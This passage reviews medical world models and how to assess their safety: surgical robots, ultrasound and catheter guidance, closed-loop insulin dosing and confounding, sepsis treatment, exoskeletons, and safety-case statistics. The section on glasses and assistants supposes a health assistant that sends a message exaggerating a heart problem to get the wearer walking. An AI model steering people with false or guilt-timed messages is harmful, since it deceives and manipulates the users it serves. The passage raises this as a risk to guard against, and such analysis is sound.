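They tested the detector on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a real da Vinci Research Kit, pulling tissue aside and inserting a shunt (a small tube). One operator provided 250 demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. With a camera near the instrument, the main model detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four training runs from different random starting points, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%, which are probably a better guide to what another laboratory would get.

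Of the 320 failures, 90 happened naturally. The researchers caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, holding the tissue in place or adding drops of blood to the camera image. Causing failures deliberately is a reasonable way to test many kinds of fault, but artificial faults may be easier to detect than the ones surgeons worry about. For example, a gripper that suddenly opens changes the image more than a needle that enters the tissue a millimetre too deep.

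The detector also can't flag a failure until after it has started, because it compares what happened with what should have happened. The delay averaged 0.98 seconds, during which an instrument moving at one centimetre per second travels about a centimetre. That may be soon enough to stop a robot that has lost its needle from carrying on, but it is too late to prevent a cut in an artery. The researchers measured the delay by replaying recorded runs, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had stopped.

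### Guiding an ultrasound probe

Ultrasound suits world models better than surgery does. The action is a small movement of the probe, the result appears on the screen almost at once, and a wrong movement usually only delays the scan. Heart scans also have standard views, so researchers can define success clearly.

Cardiac Copilot and EchoWorld both learn how the ultrasound image of a heart changes when the probe moves. A guidance system can use this knowledge to tell an inexperienced operator how to reach a standard view. Fan and colleagues rate both L2. They note that Cardiac Copilot's evaluation, which used existing scans, didn't measure any effect on patients. A more recent model learned from more than 1.36 million heart ultrasound recordings and reduced guidance errors across ten standard views.

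In recorded scans, as in recorded handovers, the person's movements don't change in response to the software. Newer systems have begun to influence how the probe moves. One plans probe movements using a map of how parts of the anatomy relate to each other. A robot using this system reached the target view on a phantom in 73.7% of trials.

Another system guides the probe to a view of the carotid artery in the neck. It uses the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, predicts a movement's effect by looking up similar moments in earlier scans, and replans as new images arrive. It reached the target view 86% of the time in closed-loop tests built from old recordings, and in 83% of attempts on volunteers whose scans were new to the system.

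The small drop from recordings to volunteers is encouraging. However, Fan and colleagues describe the system as "operator guidance", which suggests that a person held the probe and followed its advice. That person could ignore a bad suggestion and would feel when the probe was pressing too hard. The study is therefore better evidence of the quality of the advice than of the safety of a robot that acts on it.

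### Steering catheters through blood vessels

Doctors treat some strokes by pushing a thin wire and a catheter through the arteries to the brain and pulling out the clot. Liu and colleagues list this procedure among the uses of medical world models. Few hospitals have specialists who can do it. A robot that could steer the catheter without damaging the arteries might help.

Several studies use TD-MPC2, a general control algorithm that combines a latent world model with model predictive control. A learned value function estimates the rewards that would follow the end of each rollout. TD-MPC2 has no decoder that would let doctors see its predictions.

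Researchers trained TD-MPC2, which uses a world model, in simulated blood vessels modelled on different patients. Fan and colleagues report that it outperformed a baseline that learned by trial and error without a world model. Both methods faced the same task, so the comparison is useful evidence that prediction helps. The researchers also tested the system in physical artificial vessels under fluoroscopy, the live X-ray that doctors use to follow a catheter. Fan and colleagues rate this work L4.

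Tests in an artificial vessel can show whether a catheter takes the correct branch. They are less good at showing whether it would have injured a patient, because the vessel doesn't bleed or go into spasm, and its wall may be tougher than that of a diseased artery. X-ray images show where the catheter is but not how hard it presses on the wall, so a robot could reach the clot in every trial and still push too hard without the images revealing it.

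Another group tried navigation with few X-ray images in a simulated, two-dimensional set of vessels. Taking fewer images would expose the patient and staff to less radiation, but the model's errors would have more time to grow between images.

### Robots that manage without a world model

The most impressive results in autonomous surgery come from robots that don't use a learned world model. SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University, learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci robot. One network chooses the next step and gives it as a short instruction, such as to grip the gallbladder or move an arm to the left, and another turns the instruction into movements. In 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that SRT-H had successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight out of eight gallbladders from pigs without anyone taking over.

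Eight successes are too few to show that SRT-H is reliable, because a robot that failed one time in ten would still have a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs were also outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the pig's breathing. Still, SRT-H completed a long series of steps on real tissue, including cuts that it couldn't undo. None of the surgical world-model systems described here has done anything comparable.

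An older approach has achieved even more. Fan and colleagues point out that a robot using conventional planning and tracking, with no learned world model, has joined sections of bowel in living pigs. This supports Goldberg's argument that engineers should make full use of the methods they already understand.

It would be wrong to conclude that world models make surgical robots worse, because nobody has run these systems on the same task. The closest thing to a shared measure is a simulated benchmark in which Bao and colleagues compared Surgical WAM with several policies that have no world model. All the methods learned from the same demonstrations, and each had 100 attempts per task:

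| Method | Pick up needle | Move peg | Pass needle between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical WAM, with video training | 99% | 86% | 62% |
| Surgical WAM, without video training | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| DEX | 98% | 77% | 56% |
| BET | 78% | 73% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 8% | 36% | 12% |

DEX learns by trial and error with help from demonstrations, and BET copies demonstrations. Surgical WAM did much better than π0.5, the only general-purpose policy in the table, but only slightly better than these two smaller policies. It averaged 82% over the three tasks, compared with 77% for DEX, a difference that could be partly due to chance. Without the video training, Surgical WAM averaged 71%, about the same as BET.

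So the benefit seems to come more from the surgical video than from predicting the future. This still favors world models, because they can learn from video that contains no robot commands, and the other policies in the table can't. But the benchmark counts only completed tasks, not how hard the robot pulled or what else it touched, so it can't show which design is safer.

### What makes surgery hard to predict

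Cutting tissue changes it permanently. The two edges pull apart, and the force needed for the next cut depends on how the surgeon holds them. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* (Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier policy that learned to cut in a simulator of soft tissue. The policy cut accurately, but differences between the simulator and reality sometimes caused entanglement or unwanted stretching of the tissue. Those tests involved cutting in two dimensions, which is much simpler than working around an organ.

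The view is also poor. *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists blood, unsteady lighting, hidden objects and organs that change shape among the reasons why software fails to recognise instruments and anatomy. Smoke from instruments that cut with heat obscures the view further. These problems tend to occur together when something goes wrong, such as when a vessel tears, and the model then has to rely on its predictions when they are least reliable.

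A camera gives little information about force. A surgeon may notice that tissue turns pale or stretches, but by then the instrument is already pulling hard. Cables move the da Vinci's instruments, and Huang and colleagues note that the tip may not move exactly as commanded. A world model that learns from commands and images therefore has to infer both how the tissue responds and how far the instrument moved.

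Training data contains few of the errors that matter most. All 60 of He's demonstrations were successful, as were those used to train Huang's detector. NVIDIA could record dropped needles for its simulator, but nobody can collect a thousand examples of torn arteries. A detector can be trained on successes alone, but a planner has to predict what happens after an error and which action would help.

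Anatomy also differs between patients. Scar tissue from an earlier operation can fix an organ to its neighbours, and an artery may branch in an unusual place. These differences are a distribution shift for a model trained on other people's anatomy, and they often affect the patients whose operations are already the most dangerous. Training on more patients should help, although rare anatomy will still be rare in a larger collection. The Open-H-Embodiment project has collected recordings from more than 50 institutions and several types of robot, and has trained a surgical world model on them.

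### From volunteers to patients

The levels describe what a system does, and they are a poor guide to how far its testing has gone. Using Fan and colleagues' ratings, the main systems compare as follows:

| System | Level | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical WAM | L2 | Simulator |
| SurgWorld | L2 | Recordings of a robot over a rubber pad |
| Cardiac Copilot and EchoWorld | L2 | Recorded heart scans |
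| Huang's failure detector | L2 | Real robot in a laboratory |
| Catheter control with TD-MPC2 | L4 | Artificial vessels under live X-ray |
| Surgical grasping | L4 | Real robot with tissue outside the body |
| Carotid ultrasound guidance | L4 | Volunteers |

(Fan and colleagues define L4 more broadly than Zidan and colleagues, who found no medical model there.)

The most advanced test so far is therefore a feasibility study of ultrasound guidance on volunteers. The next step is a study of patients who need the scan, including those whose arteries are narrowed or hard to find. Researchers would have to check whether the images were good enough for a diagnosis and compare the results with those of trained sonographers. If the aim is a robot that holds the probe, they would also need to record how hard it pressed and how often somebody had to stop it.

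For surgery and catheters, the missing step is an earlier one, which is to show that a robot that plans with a world model works in a living animal, with a surgeon ready to take over. Living tissue bleeds and moves with each breath. The same trials should also test the robot without the world model. Otherwise, a good result would show that the robot works but not whether the model's predictions made it safer.

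## Whether the body is predictable enough for wearable devices to act on it

Many people with type 1 diabetes already wear an insulin pump that predicts their blood glucose and adjusts the dose every few minutes. No surgical robot that plans with a world model is in such routine use. But the pumps make modest predictions within tight limits, and the learned models that might replace their current prediction methods have a fault that ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal.

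Smart glasses and health assistants only advise the wearer, while insulin pumps, exoskeletons, powered prostheses and nerve stimulators act on the body directly. An app that recommends an insulin dose falls in between, because the wearer takes the dose themselves but may not be able to tell when it is too high.

### How insulin pumps use predictions

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it. A pump supplies a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct high glucose. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, give the standard calculation for a bolus:

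dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Someone with a glucose of 200 mg/dL and a target of 140, who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and still has 1 unit active from an earlier dose, needs 60/10 + (200 − 140)/30 − 1 = 7 units. Subtracting the active unit prevents insulin from accumulating across doses.

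An automated insulin delivery system uses a glucose sensor and an algorithm to adjust delivery, commonly every five minutes. Most systems predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts 30 minutes ahead and, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, can give at most one automatic correction bolus an hour. Tidepool Loop, a phone app, predicts up to six hours ahead, but Innolitics, a consultancy that summarizes cleared devices, notes that the wearer has to confirm each correction bolus.

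The fallback matters as much as the limits, because stopping insulin can be dangerous. Innolitics reports that if Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. The wearer then still gets some insulin, in an amount that doesn't depend on a prediction.

Control-IQ and CamAPS FX use model predictive control with a compact model and a few settings for each person. The MiniMed 780G mainly uses a PID controller, which responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. None of these systems runs a large neural network. CamAPS FX adapts to its wearer. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes how it starts from body weight and total daily insulin, then revises its estimates of how strongly and how long insulin works. A doctor can check those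 estimates, unlike the weights of a neural network.

Closed-loop insulin systems have had good results. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which all the systems tested reduced the time people spent with low glucose. *Closed-loop therapy* cites records from over 100,000 users of one system, the MiniMed 780G. Their glucose was in the target range 72% of the time and too low 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day.

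This shows that glucose is predictable enough for small adjustments under favourable conditions. A sensor measures glucose, the quantity that can become dangerous, and a new reading soon corrects a bad forecast. With most systems, the wearer also has to enter meals, which are among the largest disturbances to glucose. *Closed-loop systems* explains that insulin from a pump takes time to reach the bloodstream, so a system that waits for glucose to rise after a meal responds late. A pump also cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so its main remedy for an overdose is to deliver less from then on.

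### The simulator that replaced animal trials

The UVA/Padova simulator, a hand-written model from the universities of Virginia and Padua, helped bring these systems to patients. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026) describes it as a system of equations in which meals are an outside disturbance and the 13 variables include the amounts of glucose and insulin in different parts of the body. The simulator's 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) differ in traits such as weight and insulin needs.

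In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal trials of insulin control algorithms. Researchers could then go straight from simulation to human trials, which cut development time from several years to six months, according to the University of Virginia.

The simulator still made mistakes. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator* reports that patients in closed-loop trials had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients did, which means the simulator had made the algorithms look safer than they were. Its developers revised the model. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that early versions also predicted the same glucose rise from the same meal at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day.

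Comparison with real patients showed that the simulator produced too few episodes of low glucose, and the developers could add the missing biology to the equations. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, warns that a good result in the simulator doesn't guarantee one in people. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out bad designs. The precedent therefore supports using a simulator to decide what is ready for a human trial.

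### How well learned models forecast glucose

Learned models could in principle pick up patterns that the equations leave out, such as one person's response to exercise or pizza. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested several such models on data from four clinical trials. The table gives the root-mean-square error for forecasts 60 minutes ahead, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The last column gives the error from predicting that glucose will stay at its current level.

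| Trial | Ages | Best learned model | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 22.0 mg/dL | 27.9 mg/dL |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 30.7 mg/dL | 37.9 mg/dL |
| PEDAP | 2–5 | 29.5 mg/dL | 37.7 mg/dL |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 24.1 mg/dL | 31.2 mg/dL |

The best models reduced the error by only about a fifth. When a wearer's glucose is 90 mg/dL, an error of 20 or 30 mg/dL can change whether a model predicts low glucose, which is anything below 70.

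The models were also least helpful soon after a bolus, when an earlier dose may still be active. With alarms set to allow about two false alarms a day, they gave at least 15 minutes' warning of only 49.5% of low-glucose episodes that began within half an hour after a bolus, compared with 67.6% of other episodes.

Longer forecasts are harder. In *SSMCGM-Stream*, Isaac and Patel (2026) trained a model with a running latent state on recordings from people with type 1 diabetes. Its average error in forecasting glucose three hours ahead was 27 mg/dL, compared with 34 mg/dL for a forecast of no change. The model is small and fast enough to suit a wearable, taking 6.7 milliseconds per reading on an ordinary processor. It warned of low glucose a median of 25 minutes in advance, which may be enough time to eat something but is short compared with the hours that insulin keeps working.

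These are errors in forecasting what happened under the treatment people received, but a controller has to predict what would happen under a different dose.

### When insulin appears to do nothing

In this invented example, a man takes 3 units of insulin with every lunch but never records the meal. Lunch raises his glucose by 90 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 30. The recorded change is 90 − 3 × 30 = 0, so a model trained on these recordings learns that insulin has no effect on his glucose.

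The model forecasts his lunchtime glucose perfectly. But suppose he skips lunch one day and his glucose is 150. The model predicts that it will stay at 150 after 3 units of insulin, when it will fall to 60. A safety filter that uses the same model to check that glucose stays above 70 would allow the dose.

If his lunches raised glucose by 75 instead, the recorded change would be −15, and the model would learn that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 5. To bring his glucose from 150 down to 110, a planner would give 8 units, enough to lower it by 240, which is more than the 150 he has. If his lunches raised glucose by 105, the model would learn that insulin raises glucose, and the planner might then give insulin to treat low glucose.

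People take more insulin when they eat more, and pumps deliver more when glucose is rising. Statisticians call this confounding, because the meal influences both the treatment (insulin) and the result (the glucose level). *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* notes that models therefore often learn the combined effect of food and insulin. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) adds that recordings rarely include stress hormones, illness, sleep quality or the menstrual cycle, so asking people to log their meals removes only part of the confounding.

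*The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) describes a network that made this error with real recordings. It learned that insulin raises glucose overall, with a considerable rise five minutes after the dose. Isaac and Patel's model also predicts that glucose rises after insulin before it falls. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because their data contained too few correction doses given on their own.

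Namazi and Shakeri used the UVA/Padova simulator, which let them rerun the same hours with a different insulin dose. Under a simulated version of Control-IQ, more insulin was correlated with higher glucose later (about +0.45). When the researchers changed the doses themselves, more insulin was correlated with lower glucose (about −0.9). They trained seven forecasters on the Control-IQ data and tested them on changes in basal insulin. Six predicted the wrong direction of glucose change more than 90% of the time, and the seventh couldn't respond to insulin.

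The forecasters did better with boluses, and one got the direction right in 86% of cases. But the model that was best at choosing a bolus picked the best of 14 options in only 31% of episodes. Always choosing one particular option would have been right 47.5% of the time, although the researchers identified that option with hindsight. The comparison covered four hours, which may favour large doses because it leaves out later lows.

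A policy trained inside such a model could learn to dose in the wrong direction. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that learns to recommend food and insulin in an environment built on GLIMMER, a glucose forecaster trained separately for each patient. One of the six models that failed Namazi and Shakeri's test was a network trained with GLIMMER's method. That network wasn't the full GLIMMER system, so GUIDE's forecasters may behave better. But they also learned from everyday records and need the same test.

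### Making the model respond correctly

Designers can force a model to get the direction of an effect right. Cai and colleagues constrained a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, so that more insulin always lowered predicted glucose and more carbohydrate always raised it. In a two-day simulation, ten virtual adults miscounted their carbohydrates by up to 30%. They spent 90.1% of the time in the target glucose range with the new method and 85.9% with the standard calculator, with almost no low glucose in either case.

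However, the constraints fix only the direction of the effect, not its size. A model that predicts a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 5 instead of 30 satisfies them and still gives a massive overdose. Cai and colleagues also limit how far a dose may move from the previous one for the same meal, which would prevent some of the harm. They also ran the method on records from 95 patients to see what it would have advised, but no one took those doses.

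Other researchers have tested learned models in closed loop, but on virtual patients. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), a learned 30-minute forecaster checks each dose that a learned policy proposes. In the UVA/Padova simulator, this reduced the risk of low glucose by more than 60% compared with other controllers. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* reports a similar test on 20 virtual patients. Developers can use a simulator to try doses that no patient should receive, so a model trained there can avoid confounding, but it also learns any errors in how the simulator represents people.

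The most direct remedy is to vary real doses at random, within a range that doctors consider safe. Suppose the man with the unrecorded lunches flips a coin each day to choose between 2.5 and 3.5 units. His lunches raise glucose by 90 on average in both groups, so the average changes are 90 − 75 = +15 and 90 − 105 = −15. The difference of 30 mg/dL is the true effect of one unit, and the model can learn it without a record of the lunches.

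If his glucose changes vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL, he needs about 190 lunches in each group to estimate the effect to within 10 mg/dL. That takes more than a year, during which his sensitivity to insulin may change. Researchers can get an answer sooner by pooling data from many people, but that answer is an average, which may be wrong for him. A trial of 2.5 and 3.5 units also provides little evidence about the effect of 8 units or of insulin taken before a run.

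### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Confounding is harder to remove in a hospital, where doctors choose treatments for reasons they may never write down. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat this with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. They sorted intensive-care records into 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They counted how often each combination led from one state to another over four hours, and calculated which choices led most often to survival. The table of counts works as a simple world model, although it isn't a neural network. In a second set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose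 doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen.

That result could arise because doctors give unusual doses to unusually sick patients, who die more often whatever they receive. Omer Gottesman and colleagues argued in 2019 that anyone judging such a system should ask whether its data include everything that influenced the doctors, and how many patients actually received the treatment it recommends. Very few patients may have received it. For example, if doctors made a decision every four hours for three days, with an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the system each time, only about one patient in 260,000 would receive the recommended treatment at all 18 decisions.

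Newer models can also confuse the reasons for a treatment with its effects. *FlatASCEND* (2026) presents a model that generates sequences of hospital records. In tests of known drug effects, the model wrongly associated insulin with higher glucose, because doctors prescribe insulin for high glucose. It also predicted the wrong direction for a steroid effect in sepsis, probably because sicker patients receive steroids. *Beyond static risk scores* cites MedDreamer, a system trained on imagined patient histories, which reduced sepsis deaths by 20.9% in simulation. A model that makes this mistake could show such a reduction even if its treatment choices would save no one in practice. Fan and colleagues warn that differences between simulated treatments may come from confounding or missing records.

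Random assignment keeps how sick a patient looks from influencing which treatment the patient receives. In the CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, researchers randomly assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to receive either more fluid, or less fluid with earlier vasopressors. Death rates were almost the same, at about 15% and 14%. Doses tailored to each patient might still do better than either strategy, but showing that would take another trial.

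### Exoskeletons and prostheses

Walking repeats about once a second, and sensors on a leg can measure the joint angles and forces directly, so predicting it over short periods is easier than predicting glucose. Engineers can also vary the assistance from one minute to the next and measure the effect, which largely avoids confounding. But a badly timed push can cause a fall within a single step.

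Many exoskeletons estimate how far through a stride the wearer is, then apply force at a chosen point. Suppose a device expects a stride of 1.1 seconds and pushes at the ankle halfway through, after 0.55 seconds. If the wearer reaches gravel and slows to 1.3 seconds, the halfway point moves to 0.65 seconds and the push comes a tenth of a second early. The device can correct its timing when the heel next lands, but the wearer has to finish the current step with the mistimed push. A powered prosthetic knee has a similar problem at a kerb or a staircase, because it has to prepare for the new surface before the foot reaches it.

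Fatigue weakens muscles and makes strides less regular, so a device trained on rested volunteers may be least accurate when the wearer most needs help. Stroke and amputation also change how people walk, often in ways that differ from person to person.

The wearer adapts to the device as well. Katherine Poggensee and Steven Collins reported in 2021 that people took much longer to become skilled with an ankle exoskeleton than most studies allow, and that this training accounted for about half of the energy they eventually saved. A model fitted to someone's first hour with the device therefore describes a gait that will soon change. If the device adapts at the same time, it and the wearer are each adjusting to something that keeps changing. Testers would have to follow the same people for weeks to find out whether they settle into a safe gait.

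Evidence from simulation is encouraging. In 2024, Shuzhen Luo and colleagues trained a hip exoskeleton's controller entirely in a physics simulation of a person wearing the device, then used it on volunteers without further tuning. The exoskeleton reduced the energy they used for walking by about 24%. But the simulation relied on known mechanics of the body instead of a learned world model, and saving energy in healthy people is a different goal from preventing falls in frail ones.

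### Glasses and assistants that model the user

An advising device has to predict a person's intentions as well as the physical world. Fung and colleagues at Meta propose that wearable agents should learn a "mental world model" of the user's goals and intentions. They describe two roles for such agents. A coach would help with physical activities such as cooking or assembling furniture, and a tutor would help with thinking, for example by guiding a student through a mathematics problem without giving away the answer. Both would need to speak up without being asked.

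So far, the tests measure whether models understand recordings. Meta has built one benchmark for inferring a wearer's goal from what the glasses record and another, WorldPrediction, for choosing plausible actions and plans. Fung and colleagues report that language models and image generators did poorly on WorldPrediction. Models that combine vision and language did better but still invented plans that don't work. Like other tests on recordings, these benchmarks can't show whether a model's advice would help the person who receives it.

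Isaac and Patel connected their glucose model to a language model that explains forecasts and answers questions about planned meals or doses. A separate check rejects numbers and treatment claims that the glucose model doesn't support. This guards against the language model making things up, but it can't catch an error in the glucose model itself. If that model gets the effect of insulin wrong, the assistant will repeat the error in a fluent explanation.

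Predicting a person's goal is also difficult because people can do the same thing for different reasons, which call for different responses. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided to refuse. A reminder helps someone who forgot but pesters someone who decided to refuse. The paper proposes a framework in which "personal world models" predict how an individual will respond to different kinds of support and a policy chooses which kind to offer, but it does not test a device.

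Once a device can predict how its wearer will respond, it can steer the wearer. Suppose a health assistant scores each message by the predicted chance that the wearer goes for a walk. A plain reminder scores 30% and a message that exaggerates a heart problem scores 60%, so a planner that maximises walking sends the second. The prediction may be perfectly accurate, so a better model would make this problem worse. A rule against false statements would block that message but not a true one timed for when the wearer feels guilty. Ding and colleagues name manipulation and dependence among the risks. They want the policy to respect consent, prefer reversible interventions and leave the user in control, and they reject engagement as a measure of success.

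A model is also hard to check when the device using it influences what the wearer does. If smart glasses predict that the wearer wants to cook pasta and then highlight the pasta, the prediction may come true because of the highlighting. An assistant that sends reminders mainly on bad days will also collect confounded data, in which reminders seem not to work.

Varied treatment helps here, as it does with insulin, and randomising reminders is far safer than randomising doses. In a six-week study that Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019, the phone app HeartSteps randomly sent or withheld an activity suggestion up to five times a day. The suggestions increased walking at first, but the effect faded over the study. A model trained only on the first week would have overestimated the effect in later weeks.

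## How much evidence would show that the failure rate is low enough

To show that a robot injures someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 handovers, engineers would need about 30,000 real handovers without an injury. They might have to start again each time they changed the robot's world model. Other methods can reduce the number of trials, but each relies on an assumption that ordinary trials would have tested.

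Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the case that covers a learned component. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to policies that learn by trial and error. The method has six stages:

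1. Scoping: the team describes the machine, its use and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Requirements: the team turns these into terms that the component's engineers can test.
3. Data: the team checks that the training data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A training simulator has to pass the same checks.
4. Learning: the developers train the component, record their design choices and run their own tests.
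5. Verification: a separate team tests the component, using a plan that the developers haven't seen.
6. Deployment: the team tests the component inside the whole machine and logs its errors.

At each stage, the team writes part of the argument and attaches the evidence. If the component fails a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists driving systems on which such methods have been used, including a pedestrian emergency braking system and the part of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts where other road users will go.

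### A safety case for the handover arm

This invented example shows how a manufacturer might begin the safety case for a robotic arm that hands instruments to a nurse and uses a world model to choose its movements.

The arm hands 12 named instruments to a scrub nurse during planned keyhole gallbladder removals. It stands on a fixed base, never reaches over the patient, and moves at no more than 0.1 metres per second. If the operation becomes an emergency, the nurse switches it off and takes instruments from a tray.

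The conditions should also include where the nurse is looking. *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a robot that hands objects to someone who is deliberately facing away and so can't correct the robot's mistakes. Trials with nurses who watch the arm would provide little evidence about the failure rate when the nurse is watching the patient.

Next, the manufacturer lists the possible harms and a limit for each:

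| Harm | Highest acceptable rate | How the world model could contribute | Protection that doesn't use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm presses on a hand with more than 20 newtons | 1 in 10,000 handovers | Predicts that an approaching hand will stay still | Circuits that cap the arm's push and speed |
| Blade cuts a glove or hand | 1 in 100,000 | Loses track of the fingers or the direction of the blade | Holder that covers the edge |
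| Arm drops an instrument | 1 in 1,000 | Predicts a firm grip on a wet clamp | Slip sensor in the gripper |
| Instrument touches an unsterile surface | 1 in 10,000 | Omits the edge of the sterile area from the latent state | Mechanical stops that limit the arm's reach |
| Arm stops when the nurse urgently needs an instrument | 1 in 1,000 | Reports high uncertainty in a harmless situation | Second tray within the nurse's reach |

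A hospital that does 200 such operations a year, with 50 handovers in each, would have 10,000 handovers a year, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits about one hard push a year. To judge whether that is acceptable, the hospital could count how often human assistants cause the same harms.

The safety case depends on the world model much more for some harms than for others. The circuits limit the force on a still hand to 20 newtons whatever the model predicts, so the model matters only when the hand moves towards the robot arm. For drops, the slip sensor may react too late, so the case depends mostly on the model and the planner.

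The manufacturer also has to define a failure before testing starts. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) counts a handover as failed if, for example, the object falls, arrives in an unusable orientation or needs a two-handed regrasp. The graders watched videos without knowing which method had controlled the robot, which is a good precaution. But the manufacturer needs to count injuries separately, because the arm could nick a nurse's glove with a scalpel during a handover that otherwise succeeds.

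People's impressions are a poor substitute for that count. In a user study from *Intent-Handover* (2025), the average perceived-safety rating fell from 6.1 to 4.7 when the researchers turned off the rule that kept the gripper away from the person's hand. The drop shows that people felt less safe, but it doesn't measure how often the gripper would hurt them.

### The number of trials

If the arm fails at a rate p and the handovers are independent, the chance of n handovers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

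(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

| Claim | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for a clean run, at 480 handovers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 2 months |
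| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 1.7 years |

Even an arm with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit of 1 in 10,000, has only a 22% chance of passing the trial by completing 30,000 handovers without a failure. The manufacturer should therefore plan from the start for a longer trial that allows a few failures. Extending a trial only after a failure appears would make the 95% figure wrong.

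The trials also have to be independent, and 30,000 handovers to the same few people are not. If one nurse in 100 reaches for instruments in a way that makes the arm fail once in 20 handovers, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. A trial with ten nurses has a 90% chance of including nobody who reaches that way, however many handovers each nurse does. For this risk, adding nurses is much more useful than adding handovers per nurse.

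Published trials are far smaller. The humanoid in *RoboAssist*, which uses a direct policy instead of a world model, delivered the right object in 14 of 15 single-object trials. By the same kind of calculation, its true failure rate could be as high as 28%. Fifteen trials are reasonable for a first demonstration, but supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 2,000 times as many.

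Wang and colleagues point out that "no collision observed" supports a claim only about the version, scenarios and amount of use that the team tested. If developers retrain the model every month, they would need 1,000 collision-free handovers a day to renew the claim. They can keep some of the evidence, such as tests of the current-limiting circuit, which a new model doesn't change. But a new encoder can invalidate thresholds set on the old latent states, and a new dynamics network can invalidate a filter's safety margins.

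### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

A manufacturer might hope to avoid so many trials by testing each layer of protection separately. In this example, the world model makes a dangerous wrong prediction in 1% of handovers, and a monitor misses 5% of the dangers in its own tests. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05%, or 50 failures in 100,000 handovers.

That is correct only if the monitor is as good at catching the model's mistakes as it is at catching the dangers in its tests. The correct formula is

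failure rate = P(wrong prediction) × P(monitor misses it, given that the prediction is wrong)

If the monitor uses the same latent state as the planner, it may miss 60% of those cases. The failure rate would then be 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000, which is 12 times as high.

A gap of this size is plausible. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter that shared the world model's latent state missed hazards from the block more than eight times as often as it missed hazards in general.

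Engineers can measure the second probability directly, but this may not reduce the number of trials they need. In 10,000 handovers, a model that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 100 wrong predictions. If the monitor catches all 100, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3%, and the upper limit on the combined failure rate is 1% × 3%, or 0.03%. The 3/n rule gives the same limit for 10,000 handovers without a failure, and it requires no knowledge of the layers. Separate testing helps only if engineers can produce wrong predictions more easily than by waiting for them, and if those predictions resemble the ones that occur in use.

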